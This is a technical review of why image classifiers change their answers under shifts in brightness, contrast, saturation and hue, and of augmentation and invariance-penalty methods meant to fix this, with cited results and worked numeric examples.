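Suppose someone darkens a picture by multiplying every pixel by the same number s. A network that only multiplied, added and applied the ReLU function would give the same answer as before. The proof, which Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) set out in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, takes two lines. For a layer with weights W, a picture x and any positive s:

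1. ReLU(W·sx) = max(0, s·Wx) = s·ReLU(Wx), so each layer passes the factor s on to the next.
2. Every class score is therefore s times its old value, and the highest score stays highest.

Layers that take the maximum or average of neighbouring values also pass the factor on. So do the skip connections in a ResNet, which add a block's input to its output.

The proof doesn't apply to ordinary networks because their units also add a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum. Training sets the bias, so it doesn't shrink when the picture darkens. Suppose a picture has a single pixel with value x, and two classes have scores 2x − 1 and x. At x = 2 the first class wins by 3 to 2, but at x = 0.8 the second wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Without the −1, the first class would win at every positive x.

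Geng and colleagues trained the same designs with and without biases, then multiplied the test pictures by smaller and smaller factors. They call this a change of contrast, but it is a change of brightness as defined here. CIFAR-100 is a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes.

| Network | Unaltered | × 0.25 | × 0.1 | × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with biases | 75.4% | 66.7% | 47.3% | 0.2% |
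| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, no biases | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with biases | 67.6% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, no biases | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

As s approaches zero, every picture approaches black, and the scores of a network with biases approach those it gives a black picture. Eventually the network gives every picture the same label, which is correct for 1% of pictures on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 with biases fell to 0.1% at a factor of 0.001. Something similar may explain why Geirhos and colleagues found that networks' wrong answers were concentrated in a few categories at low contrast, since a picture with almost no contrast is close to a uniform grey.

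A constant can also enter before the first layer. Software usually subtracts the average colour of the training set from each picture. For ImageNet this average is 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software then divides each channel by a fixed spread of about 0.22 to 0.23. If w is a filter in the first layer and μ is the average colour, the filter computes

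w·(x − μ) = w·x − w·μ,

and the last term is a bias in all but name. A red value of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.485)/0.229 = 0.50 after this step. Halve the brightness and the red value of 0.3 becomes −0.81, so the sign flips. A network without biases is therefore no longer invariant to darkening if the software subtracts an average first. It is instead invariant to a change that moves every pixel towards the training set's average colour by the same proportion, which is a contrast change with a fixed centre.

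Brightness can also change by addition, as in ImageNet-C, and the effect then depends on the filters' weights. If S is the sum of a filter's weights, the three kinds of change affect its response as follows.

| Change | New pixel value | New response of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, multiplied by f | f·x | f·(w·x) |
| Brightness, b added | x + b | w·x + b·S |
| Contrast, factor f around the average grey m | f·x + (1 − f)·m | f·(w·x) + (1 − f)·m·S |

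A filter with weights −1 and 1 on two neighbouring pixels with values 0.3 and 0.7 has a response of 0.4. Adding 0.2 to both pixels doesn't change the response, because the weights sum to zero. If the weights are −0.5 and 1, they sum to 0.5, so the response rises by half the offset, from 0.55 to 0.65. If every filter in the first layer had weights that summed to zero and no unit had a bias, changes in brightness and contrast would not affect the network's predicted class, except through clipping and rounding. Ordinary training doesn't impose either condition.

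This explanation accounts for why a classifier can give a wrong answer, but not for how often it does. Two networks can have the same design, with constants in the same places, and differ greatly in how they handle altered pictures. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) compares two copies of a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet. The copy trained only on ImageNet had a mean corruption error of 66.6 on ImageNet-C, while the copy first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures had 51.7. These scores average over noise, blur and weather as well as light, but the difference must come from the values the weights and constants took during training.

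### Stored averages in batch normalisation

Many networks, including the ResNets, contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a standard range. During training, such a layer takes each feature channel, subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of pictures and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies by one learned number, γ, and adds another, β. When the finished network classifies a single picture there is no batch to average over, so the layer uses a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that it stored during training. For a feature value z it computes

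γ·(z − μ)/σ + β.

Batch normalisation is another source of biases. After training, its mean, variance, scale and shift are fixed, so it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2, γ is 1 and β is 0, and a certain ear shape produces a value of 6. The layer turns 6 into 1, which the ReLU lets through. If halving the picture's brightness halves the feature to 3, the layer turns it into −0.5 and the ReLU sets it to zero, so later layers receive no sign of the ear from this channel. Over a set of equally darkened pictures, the true mean would be 2 and the true standard deviation 1, and the layer would turn 3 into 1 if it used those values. A change of brightness or contrast affects the whole picture, so it can shift many channels at once.

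If this mismatch causes errors, replacing the stored mean and spread of each channel with values measured on the altered images should remove some of those errors. Schneider and colleagues found that this replacement raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. They also found that the distance between the stored and measured values predicted the error rate well, especially within a single family of corruptions, such as blur.

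The evidence is much weaker for light and contrast. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports separate results for each corruption, using a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at severity 3. The last column is for a copy of the network trained on the same corruption.

| Corruption | Stored figures | Figures from 32 altered pictures | Trained on the corruption |
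|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |

New figures nearly doubled the accuracy on noise, did nothing for contrast and lowered the accuracy on brightness by 8 points. The brightness result doesn't quite refute the mismatch, because the network was already within about a point of the copy trained on bright pictures, which left little to repair, and 32 pictures give only a rough estimate of a mean. Estimation error can do real harm in this network. When Benz and colleagues replaced both the means and the spreads, its average accuracy over all the corruptions rose from 68.2% to 73.0%, but when they replaced only the spreads, it rose to 79.3%. On contrast, a gain from better figures and an equal loss from poor estimates could have cancelled out, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. ResNet-20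 also gained less from new figures than the seven other networks that Benz and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training.

Networks without batch normalisation are fragile too. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 that normalises groups of channels within each picture, and another that replaces normalisation with carefully chosen starting weights. Their mean corruption errors were 72.4 and 72.0, against 76.7 for the ordinary version. Schneider and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation isn't why networks are susceptible to corruptions, and that a network without it probably has the same shift in its features, in a form that is harder to correct. New normalisation figures also barely helped networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion pictures (51.7 before and 51.6 after).

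Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*, tested programs that outline camouflaged animals, scoring the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. The best of them, built on a ResNet-50, scored 0.734 on unaltered pictures, 0.731 on darkened ones and 0.729 on ones with reduced contrast, averaged over factors from 0.85 down to 0.3. Sayem attributes part of this stability to batch normalisation but didn't test the idea. It seems doubtful, because a layer with stored averages applies the same multiplication and addition to a dark picture as to a bright one. A likelier reason is that finding an outline depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, and uniform darkening keeps their pattern. The result still shows that constants and stored averages don't always lead to large errors.

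### Colour as a clue to the label

Frogs are often green, and aeroplanes usually have blue sky behind them. Using these regularities helps a network classify ordinary test pictures, so training encourages it to do so. In the doctoral thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) found that deep classifiers strongly tend to ignore features that don't help to separate the classes. By that reasoning, a network should remain sensitive to colour where colour separates its classes, as it does for lemons and limes.

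In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk looked for this use of colour in individual units of VGG-19. They fed the network a set of photographs in colour and again in grey, and compared each unit's average activity on the two versions. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the difference was more than twice the standard deviation for its layer, and about 7.1% of the units in each layer met this threshold. They then showed the network 100 plain images, each of a single hue, and most of the colour-sensitive units responded most strongly to just one or two hues. One unit near the end of the network responded to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were all of yellow buses.

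A unit like that could plausibly cause errors when someone shifts the hue of a bus. But the 7.1% figure is a poor measure of how much the network relies on colour, because the threshold depends on the spread within each layer. About 4.6% of units would pass it in any layer whose differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, however small those differences were. Engilberge and colleagues also found that most units responded about equally to colour and grey pictures, and that average sensitivity to colour fell with depth while units became more specific to particular classes. They didn't test whether switching off the colour-sensitive units made the network's answers more stable.

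*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found higher shares of colour-selective units in VGG-M, a smaller network, using a different index. These units made up 40% of the first layer, 30% of the second and around 20% of deeper ones. In both studies, colour matters most in the early layers but still matters in deeper ones.

Colour can also affect how a network detects shapes. A unit in the first layer adds up red, green and blue values with fixed weights, so it tends to respond to an edge between particular colours, such as orange above blue, and not to edges in general. If the same edge runs from blue to orange, the weighted sum changes sign and the ReLU sets it to zero. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that no single unit of this kind can tell edges of arbitrary colours from random noise. When they trained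 one for this task, it was 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Three filters followed by a second layer reached 99.9%. In a VGG-16 trained to classify photographs, the best second-layer units reached only about 60% to 63%, while the best third-layer units reached between 87% and 98%, depending on the angle of the edge.

They then built a first layer that couldn't make this mixture. Each of its units applies the same small filter, with weights that sum to zero, to the red, green and blue channels separately, then adds the absolute values of the three results. The response doesn't depend on the overall level of any channel or on which side of an edge is lighter. They tested networks with and without this layer on pictures with randomly shifted hue and saturation and on photographic negatives. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel pictures.

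| Network | Unaltered | Shifted colours | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82.8% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, edge units | 77.5% | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 52.4% | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, edge units | 44.1% | 33.6% | 42.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost 25.8% of its accuracy when the colours shifted, and the network with edge units lost 5.6%. The result on negatives is near-perfect because a negative replaces x with 1 − x, which reverses the sign of a zero-sum filter's response, and the absolute value then removes the sign. The edge-unit network's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures suggests that colour added about 5 points to the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet.

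On Tiny ImageNet, the new network classified only 2.6 percentage points more of the colour-shifted pictures correctly. The share of accuracy lost to the shifts fell from 41.0% to 23.9%, but mostly because the new network was less accurate on the unshifted pictures. The new layer changes three things at once (the zero sum, the shared filter and the absolute value), so the experiment can't show which of them produced the gain.

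Another result counts against early colour-bound filters as the main cause. Le and Kayal trained an ordinary VGG on colour-shifted pictures, and it lost only 2.3% of its accuracy to such shifts, even though it kept its ordinary first layer. Its early responses to edges still varied with colour about as much as before, so its later layers must have learned to compensate for the variation. It still lost 37.7% of its accuracy on negatives.

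Le and Kayal also noticed a flaw in the earlier colour-shift test by Hosseini and Poovendran. When the saturation shift is large and the software clips the result, faint details can become prominent and prominent ones can disappear. Classifiers therefore probably made some of their errors in that test because the image's structure had changed. Le and Kayal kept their own saturation shifts small to avoid this.

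### Gaps in the training photographs

People usually keep and share photographs with reasonable exposure and natural colours, so a training set built from the web probably contains few very dark, low-contrast or green-tinted ones. Training corrects a network's errors only on pictures in the training set. In the example with scores 2x − 1 and x, suppose that every training picture of the first class has a brightness between 1.5 and 3. The network classifies all of them correctly, so nothing in training corrects the switch in its answer at x = 1, which the constant −1 causes.

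The last column of the table from Benz and colleagues supports this account. A ResNet-20 trained on low-contrast pictures classified 91.6% of such pictures correctly, and one of the same design trained without them got 80.6%. The second network's errors on low contrast therefore came mostly from the lack of such pictures in its training. Geng and colleagues similarly found that, after training on darkened pictures, networks with biases did about as well as those without at factors from 0.25 to 0.01, though the networks with biases still failed at 0.001 and below. Schneider and colleagues' result with 3.5 billion pictures is also consistent with this but is harder to interpret, because such a large collection adds new objects, viewpoints and backgrounds along with new lighting.

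If narrow data were the whole explanation, a classifier trained evenly on every kind of light should be stable. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) built such a training set by rendering about half a million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories, each model under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting. Every scene had one to four lamps, with positions, sizes and colours drawn evenly from fixed ranges. All objects had the same plain surface and the background never changed, so colour and setting gave no clue to the category. They drew the test pictures from the same ranges.

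A ResNet-18 correctly classified 75% of new pictures of the same models, and its errors followed no clear pattern of camera position. Madan and colleagues then took pictures that it had classified correctly and searched for nearby settings that would make it fail. The search found an error for 42% of the pictures when it changed only the lighting, by an average of 6.5% of the range of the lighting settings. It found an error for 71% when it changed only the camera, by an average of 1.8%. A vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches, failed for 65% with lighting changes and 85% with camera changes.

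To find out why, Madan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which each example was a list of random numbers and the two classes came from ranges that didn't overlap. Their networks classified more than 99% of fresh examples correctly, yet the search found an error near almost every one until the training set passed a critical size. That size increased roughly a hundredfold when the lists grew from 20 numbers to 100. With lists of 500 numbers, 10 million training examples weren't enough. The errors lay in a band along the true border between the classes, where a random sample contains few examples. They conclude that spreading training examples evenly isn't enough to prevent such errors when the space of possible inputs is large, because a network can be slightly wrong everywhere along the border.

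This finding limits the narrow-data explanation but doesn't overturn it. Searching for the worst nearby picture reveals little about the average one, as the gap between Hosseini and Poovendran's two results showed. A network that already misclassifies a quarter of ordinary pictures will also be close to failing on many that it gets right. Moving a lamp changes the shadows on an object as well as the brightness of its pixels, so the lighting changes weren't purely photometric. The study does rule out the idea that errors under mild changes of light must come from a biased training set. It also rules out colour as a shortcut to the label in this case, because colour carried no information about the category.

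### Pictures that no longer contain the answer

Some errors are unavoidable because the change removes the information needed to tell classes apart. At a brightness factor of zero, photographs of a wolf and a dog are both plain black, so no classifier can get both right. Geng and colleagues showed that a network without bias terms gives every class a score of zero on a black image. Ordinary networks score some classes higher than others, and the vision transformer they tested strongly favoured certain classes.

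Rounding to whole numbers produces the same effect before the factor reaches zero. After darkening by a factor of 0.01, only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 remain, and after a factor of 0.001 every pixel rounds to 0. Geng and colleagues report a constant 73.8% at even smaller factors, which is possible only because the network received unrounded numbers. If the darkened image were saved with whole-number values, the information would be lost, and even a network proven invariant to scaling could not recover it.

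Training a network on the altered pictures can help measure how much of the problem is lost information. If the trained network gets 91.6% of low-contrast pictures right, the pictures must contain enough detail for at least that accuracy, so lost information explains little of the 11-point gap on contrast at severity 3 on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues treat the 91.6% as an approximate upper limit on the accuracy a repaired network could reach. ImageNet-C's severity 5 is much harsher, and the same test for ImageNet would need a ResNet-50 trained on such pictures.

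### Which cause fits which change

For darkening, the constants are the best-supported cause, because removing them eliminates the whole effect. Narrow training data then determines how soon the errors begin. For brightening, clipping is the more likely cause of the large losses that Hu and colleagues found at doubled brightness. Geng and colleagues tested only factors below 1, and their proof does not hold above 1 because of clipping.

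Contrast changes combine a scaling with an offset, so constants, stored averages and unbalanced filters could all contribute to changed answers. The strongest direct evidence is for a lack of low-contrast training images, since the ResNet-20 recovered nearly all its accuracy after training on them. It is unknown how much of ResNet-50's 37-point loss on ImageNet-C has the same cause, because some of the contrast changes in that test may be too strong for any classifier.

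Multiplying saturation by a factor f also multiplies the response of a filter that subtracts green from red by f, but it doesn't change the response of a filter that weights the channels like luma. The scores of classes that depend on colour therefore shift relative to the others, and the scaling proof doesn't apply. The small losses in most tests suggest that networks rely mostly on patterns of light and dark. Le and Kayal shifted hue and saturation together, so their results don't isolate the effect of saturation.

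Of the four changes, hue shifts are most clearly linked to classifiers' use of colour as a clue, because they preserve outlines but give objects colours they seldom had in the training photographs. Constants such as biases matter less here, since a 120-degree rotation only swaps values between channels and would disrupt even a network without biases. Part of the drop in accuracy may still come from the change in luma that an HSV hue shift causes. Repeating the hue tests with a luminosity correction like the one in *LucidPPN* would separate the effect of luma from that of colour.

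Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and much of it from small ones on tiny pictures. None of these studies varies constants, colour cues and the range of training pictures within one design, so they cannot establish how many of a network's changed answers each factor causes.

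## Training classifiers on altered images

If a shortage of dark, faded and oddly coloured photographs causes many of the errors, the obvious repair is to put such pictures into the training set. Nobody has to take new photographs, because software can alter the old ones during training, a technique known as augmentation. Each time a training picture comes up, the program

1. draws a random strength, such as a brightness factor between 0.6 and 1.4;
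2. alters the picture by that amount;
3. keeps the original label;
4. updates the network's weights as it would for an unaltered picture.

A network may process the same photograph a hundred times in training. Augmentation changes the light and colours each time but keeps the label the same, so features that vary between copies become less useful for predicting the label. This assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label, which is false for a lemon recoloured green if lime is also one of the classes. Colour jitter, the common version, changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue together by random amounts.

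The method is as old as the networks themselves. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, added a small random shift to the colour of each training picture, the same for every pixel:

x′ = x + α₁λ₁p₁ + α₂λ₂p₂ + α₃λ₃p₃.

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three directions in RGB space along which ImageNet's pixels vary, λ is the amount of variation along each, and each α is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The direction with the most variation runs roughly from black to white, so the shift is mostly a change of brightness with a slight tint. Training with these shifts lowered the error rate on unaltered images by more than one percentage point.

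Mertens and colleagues noticed that the PyTorch version of AlexNet they tested omits this step. The original network may therefore have been more robust than their figures suggest, though probably not by much under strong hue shifts, since a small uniform offset is a poor approximation of a hue rotation.

### Random hue and saturation

Mertens and colleagues then continued training three of their finished networks on ImageNet, rotating each picture's hue by a random angle (mean 0, standard deviation 30 degrees). In a second version, they also multiplied the saturation by a random factor (mean 1, standard deviation 0.5). The last two columns give prediction agreement, averaged over the same hue shifts and saturation factors as in their first test.

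| Network | Random changes in retraining | Clean accuracy | Same label, all hue shifts | Same label, all saturation factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.6% | 43.1% | 74.6% |
| | hue | 56.4% | 58.7% | 74.8% |
| | hue and saturation | 56.5% | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| VGG-16 | none | 71.6% | 65.9% | 88.3% |
| | hue | 71.4% | 77.8% | 88.0% |
| | hue and saturation | 71.4% | 79.3% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-18 | none | 69.7% | 65.9% | 87.4% |
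| | hue | 70.3% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
| | hue and saturation | 70.2% | 77.9% | 93.1% |

Agreement under hue shifts rose by 12 to 19 points, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. For hue shifts within 30 degrees, the networks retrained on both changes lost less than one point of accuracy, but AlexNet still changed more than a third of its labels under the full range of shifts. Mertens and colleagues decided when to stop training using results on the unaltered validation images, then altered the same images for the final test, so the scores may be slightly too high.

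They also retrained only AlexNet's last three layers, which turn its features into class scores, and kept its convolutional filters fixed. This raised agreement under hue shifts to 57.6%. Retraining the whole network did better, and they conclude that the filters are the crucial part of a robust network. That conclusion is doubtful, because retraining the last three layers alone produced about three-quarters of the gain. This is consistent with Le and Kayal's VGG, in which later layers compensated for early filters that still depended on colour.

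### Random contrast

The largest reported gain from training on altered images is for contrast. In *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) trained five ImageNet-pretrained networks for five more passes through the data, setting the contrast of each image at random between 1% and 100%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and contrast c, their formula x′ = c·x + (1 − c)/2 moves each value towards mid-grey. The table gives validation accuracy for two of the five networks.

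| Contrast left | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | InceptionV3, before | InceptionV3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 74% | 77% | 77% |
| 50% | 69% | 74% | 77% | 77% |
| 15% | 40% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| 5% | 7% | 71% | 49% | 75% |
| 1% | 0% | 52% | 0% | 60% |

ResNet-50 began far worse than InceptionV3 at low contrast and finished close to it. Most of the gain came in the first pass.

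This helps to explain ResNet-50's 37-point loss on ImageNet-C's contrast test. That test goes down to a contrast factor of 0.05, at which the retrained network lost only 3 points, so most of the original loss probably came from a lack of low-contrast pictures in training, rather than from pictures too faint to classify. The comparison is inexact because ImageNet-C fades pictures towards their own average colour and stores them as compressed files, which lose some faint detail. At 1% contrast, a picture saved in whole numbers has at most four values per channel, so part of the accuracy in the last row may depend on unrounded pixel values.

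A more controlled experiment supports the claim that contrast augmentation is sufficient for invariance to contrast. Three network designs were trained from scratch for ten passes through the training data, with no other augmentation. Every network trained on random contrast kept its full accuracy down to 5% contrast and about half of it at 1%. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, mattered much less than contrast augmentation, and the choice of design hardly mattered.

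It is less clear how retraining changed the networks. The weights before and after retraining were more than 99.9% correlated, with the largest differences in the first few layers. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found no filter or layer whose activity distinguished the low-contrast pictures a network classified correctly from those it got wrong. Retraining normally also updates the stored averages in batch normalisation layers, which may have helped ResNet-50. This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 has no such layers and its accuracy at 5% contrast still rose from 15% to 65%.

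They also report no side effects. At full contrast, four of the five networks kept the same accuracy to the nearest point, and VGG-16 gained a point. *WeMix* (2020) found that accuracy fell slightly when networks were trained directly on contrast factors drawn from 0.1 to 1.9, and got better results by dropping the altered pictures near the end of training. The results may differ because half of that range raises the contrast, which clips bright and dark areas, whereas Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner only lowered it. They also repaired finished networks, whereas *WeMix* altered pictures from the start of training.

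### Imitating real light

These formulas are easy to apply but don't always resemble what a camera does. A camera set for the wrong kind of light gives the whole photograph a colour cast. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, found that such casts lowered the accuracy of six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, by 10 to 11 points each. Jitter imitates these casts badly. The camera corrects for the light by scaling the sensor's raw readings (white balance), then applies curves and colour adjustments that are not simple multiplications, so scaling the three channels of the finished file doesn't reproduce the error.

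Afifi and Brown learned the effect of incorrect white balance from examples. They used 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other renderings of the same raw data, at five colour temperatures from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin and in two photographic styles. For each altered rendering, they fitted a matrix that converts the correct colours into the altered ones, using squares and products of the channels as well as the channels themselves. To alter a new picture, the program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar mix of colours, blends their matrices, giving more weight to closer matches, and applies the result to every pixel.

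They then compared this augmentation with two kinds of ordinary jitter, one shifting the RGB channels and the other changing hue, saturation and value. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The last two columns come from 518 raw photographs, which they rendered with standard camera software.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, simulated casts | Camera files, automatic white balance | Camera files, varied white balance |
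|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 93.3% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| With HSV jitter | 92.3% | 86.4% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| With RGB jitter | 92.2% | 87.2% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| With simulated white-balance errors | 92.6% | 88.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% |

Afifi and Brown acknowledge that the simulated colour casts favour the new method, because the same program made both the training and the test pictures. The camera files are a fairer test. The new method beat ordinary training by 9.2 points on the simulated casts but by only 5.4 on the camera files, where it beat RGB jitter by less than one point, so simple jitter achieved most of the improvement and realism added a little.

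*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) goes further by training a separate network to convert pictures from one condition to another, such as dark to bright, using unlabelled photographs from both. The classifier then trains on the converted pictures with their original labels. The tests used real variation in photographs of traffic signs and house numbers, sorted into groups of low, medium and high brightness or contrast. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a dissertation with a chapter on this method, reports that the usual training methods reached around 50% accuracy when classifiers trained on dark traffic signs were tested on bright ones, and that model-based training improved on them by 10 to 20%.

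Even in the best of those results, the classifier misreads at least roughly three in ten bright signs. The method also needs photographs from the target condition, though they don't have to be labeled, so it doesn't help with lighting that the designers haven't anticipated. Photographs sorted by brightness probably also differ in other ways, such as weather and time of day, so the drop to 50% measures the combined effect of brightness and these other differences.

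### Matching two views of a picture

Colour jitter has another use, in networks that learn without labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR, in which the program makes two altered copies, or views, of every picture in a large batch. The network must give the two views of one picture similar features and views of different pictures dissimilar ones. For views i and j of the same picture, the penalty is

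ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two views' features, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every view k in the batch other than i. Suppose that τ is 0.5 and the batch contains one partner view and two views of another picture. If the similarity to the partner is 0.8 and the similarity to the others is 0.2, the fraction is 0.62 and the penalty is 0.47. If all three similarities are 0.2, the fraction is one-third, as if the network were guessing, and the penalty rises to 1.10.

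Each view is a random crop of the picture, enlarged to full size. Two crops of a beach photograph usually contain the same blues and yellows, so a network could pair them by comparing their colours, without recognising anything in them. Chen and colleagues showed that the distribution of pixel values is enough to tell pictures apart, and conjectured that networks use this shortcut.

Their remedy is strong colour jitter. At full strength, it adds up to 0.8 to the brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies contrast and saturation by factors from 0.2 to 1.8, and shifts the hue by up to 72 degrees in either direction. The jitter is applied to 80% of views, and 20% of views are turned grey, so in 36% of pairs at least one view has no colour. A blue sea in one view may be green or grey in the other, so the network has to match the views by shape and texture rather than colour.

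"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" reports how color jitter affects a ResNet-50 trained without labels to pair altered views of the same image. Without jitter, the network can take a shortcut and match views by their similar colors. After training, the network was frozen, and a simple classifier on top of its features was tested on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Raising the jitter strength from one-eighth to full raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. With ordinary supervised training, the same increase lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%, because a network trained with labels has less need of protection from the shortcut and loses a useful clue. The shortcut explanation also fits the finding that a network trained with only one kind of alteration paired the views almost perfectly but learned poor features.

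None of this measures invariance directly. SimCLR applies its penalty to the output of a small extra network, which the user discards after training. The classifier uses the features from the layer before that network, and those features can still contain colour information that the network removed. Better evidence comes from the 2021 comparison of people with 52 models, in which models trained with random colour distortion did unusually well at low contrast.

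### Penalising the change itself

Ordinary augmentation rewards the right answer on each altered copy, but nothing in it compares one copy with another. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, tested whether the features become invariant anyway. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random geometric changes, brightness and contrast. For each layer they calculated

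invariance = 1 − (distance between a picture and its altered copy) / (average distance between the picture and other pictures),

with distance measured as the mean squared difference between features. If altering a picture moves its features by 2 and a different picture is typically 8 away, the score is 0.75. After training, no layer scored higher than the raw pixels did.

They then added a penalty for the distance between altered copies of the same picture, relative to the distance between all pictures in the batch. The penalty had ten times as much weight in the last layer as in the first. Features now became more invariant with depth, except in the final layer, which produces the class scores. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, and training took about 10% longer.

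*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) reports that training a ResNet with an augmentation made all but the first one or two layers more invariant to that augmentation than in a network trained without augmentation. This is compatible with the first finding of Hernández-García and colleagues, who compared each layer with the pixels. Augmentation can make features more stable than they would otherwise have been and still leave them no more stable than the pixels.

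Other methods penalise a change in the output. *AugMix* (2019) alters each picture through several random chains of simple operations and blends the results, which gives varied pictures without degrading them as badly as one long chain would. It then adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the original and two altered copies differ. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which applies the same penalty to other designs, including vision transformers, writes the total loss as

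loss = L(p₀, y) + 12 × JSD(p₀, p₁, p₂).

L is the usual classification loss on the original picture, y is its label, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three versions. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they move away from their average.

If there are two classes, the network might give the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original picture, 0.6 on one altered copy and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.6, the divergence is about 0.14, and multiplying by 12 gives a penalty of 1.6. The classification loss on the original is only 0.1, so the penalty makes up nearly all of the total loss. The penalty doesn't use the label and would be zero for a network that gave every picture the same probabilities, but the classification loss rules out that solution.

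This penalty is closer to prediction agreement than the one on features, and the inner layers can still encode colour as long as the output doesn't depend on it. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a simpler loss for medical images, which adds the classification loss on a contrast-shifted copy, multiplied by a chosen weight. This loss penalises wrong answers on the copy but doesn't directly penalise a difference between the outputs for the original and the copy.

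### How far the invariance reaches

Training on an alteration can work extremely well for that alteration but poorly for others. In a 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using 16 everyday categories. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but on other distortions the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm. In the clearest failure, networks trained on black and white specks performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

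Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except specks. Each did well on the eight distortions it was trained on, but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise left out of its training, where chance is about 6% and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that augmentation alone may not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

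Training on altered images may work better for changes of light and colour than for noise. Noise alters every pixel independently, so a typical picture can change in about 150,000 separate ways. Changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue can be described with only four numbers, and random draws can cover their useful range fairly densely. Madan and colleagues found that the amount of training data needed grows steeply with the number of varying quantities, which is consistent with this.

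Evidence is mixed on whether training on one photometric change helps with another. In the retraining by Mertens and colleagues, adding random hue shifts changed agreement under saturation changes by 0.3 points or less in all three networks. Adding random saturation to the random hue raised agreement under hue shifts by a further 1 to 4 points, though the runs may have differed in length. Afifi and Brown found more transfer when they trained AlexNet with random changes to hue, saturation and value, which gave about 70% of the improvement on real colour casts that their specially designed method achieved.

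Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner also tested their contrast-trained networks on other changes, including gamma correction, which raises each pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power. A power of 0.3 turns 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.81, squeezing most of the picture into the bright half of the scale, much as lower contrast squeezes it towards the middle. The retrained networks did up to about 20 points better on powers below 1. Powers above 1 darken the picture and stretch its bright areas, which their training never did, and the networks did up to 2 points worse on these. Only two of the five networks improved on colour casts. The retraining made no difference on blur or noise.

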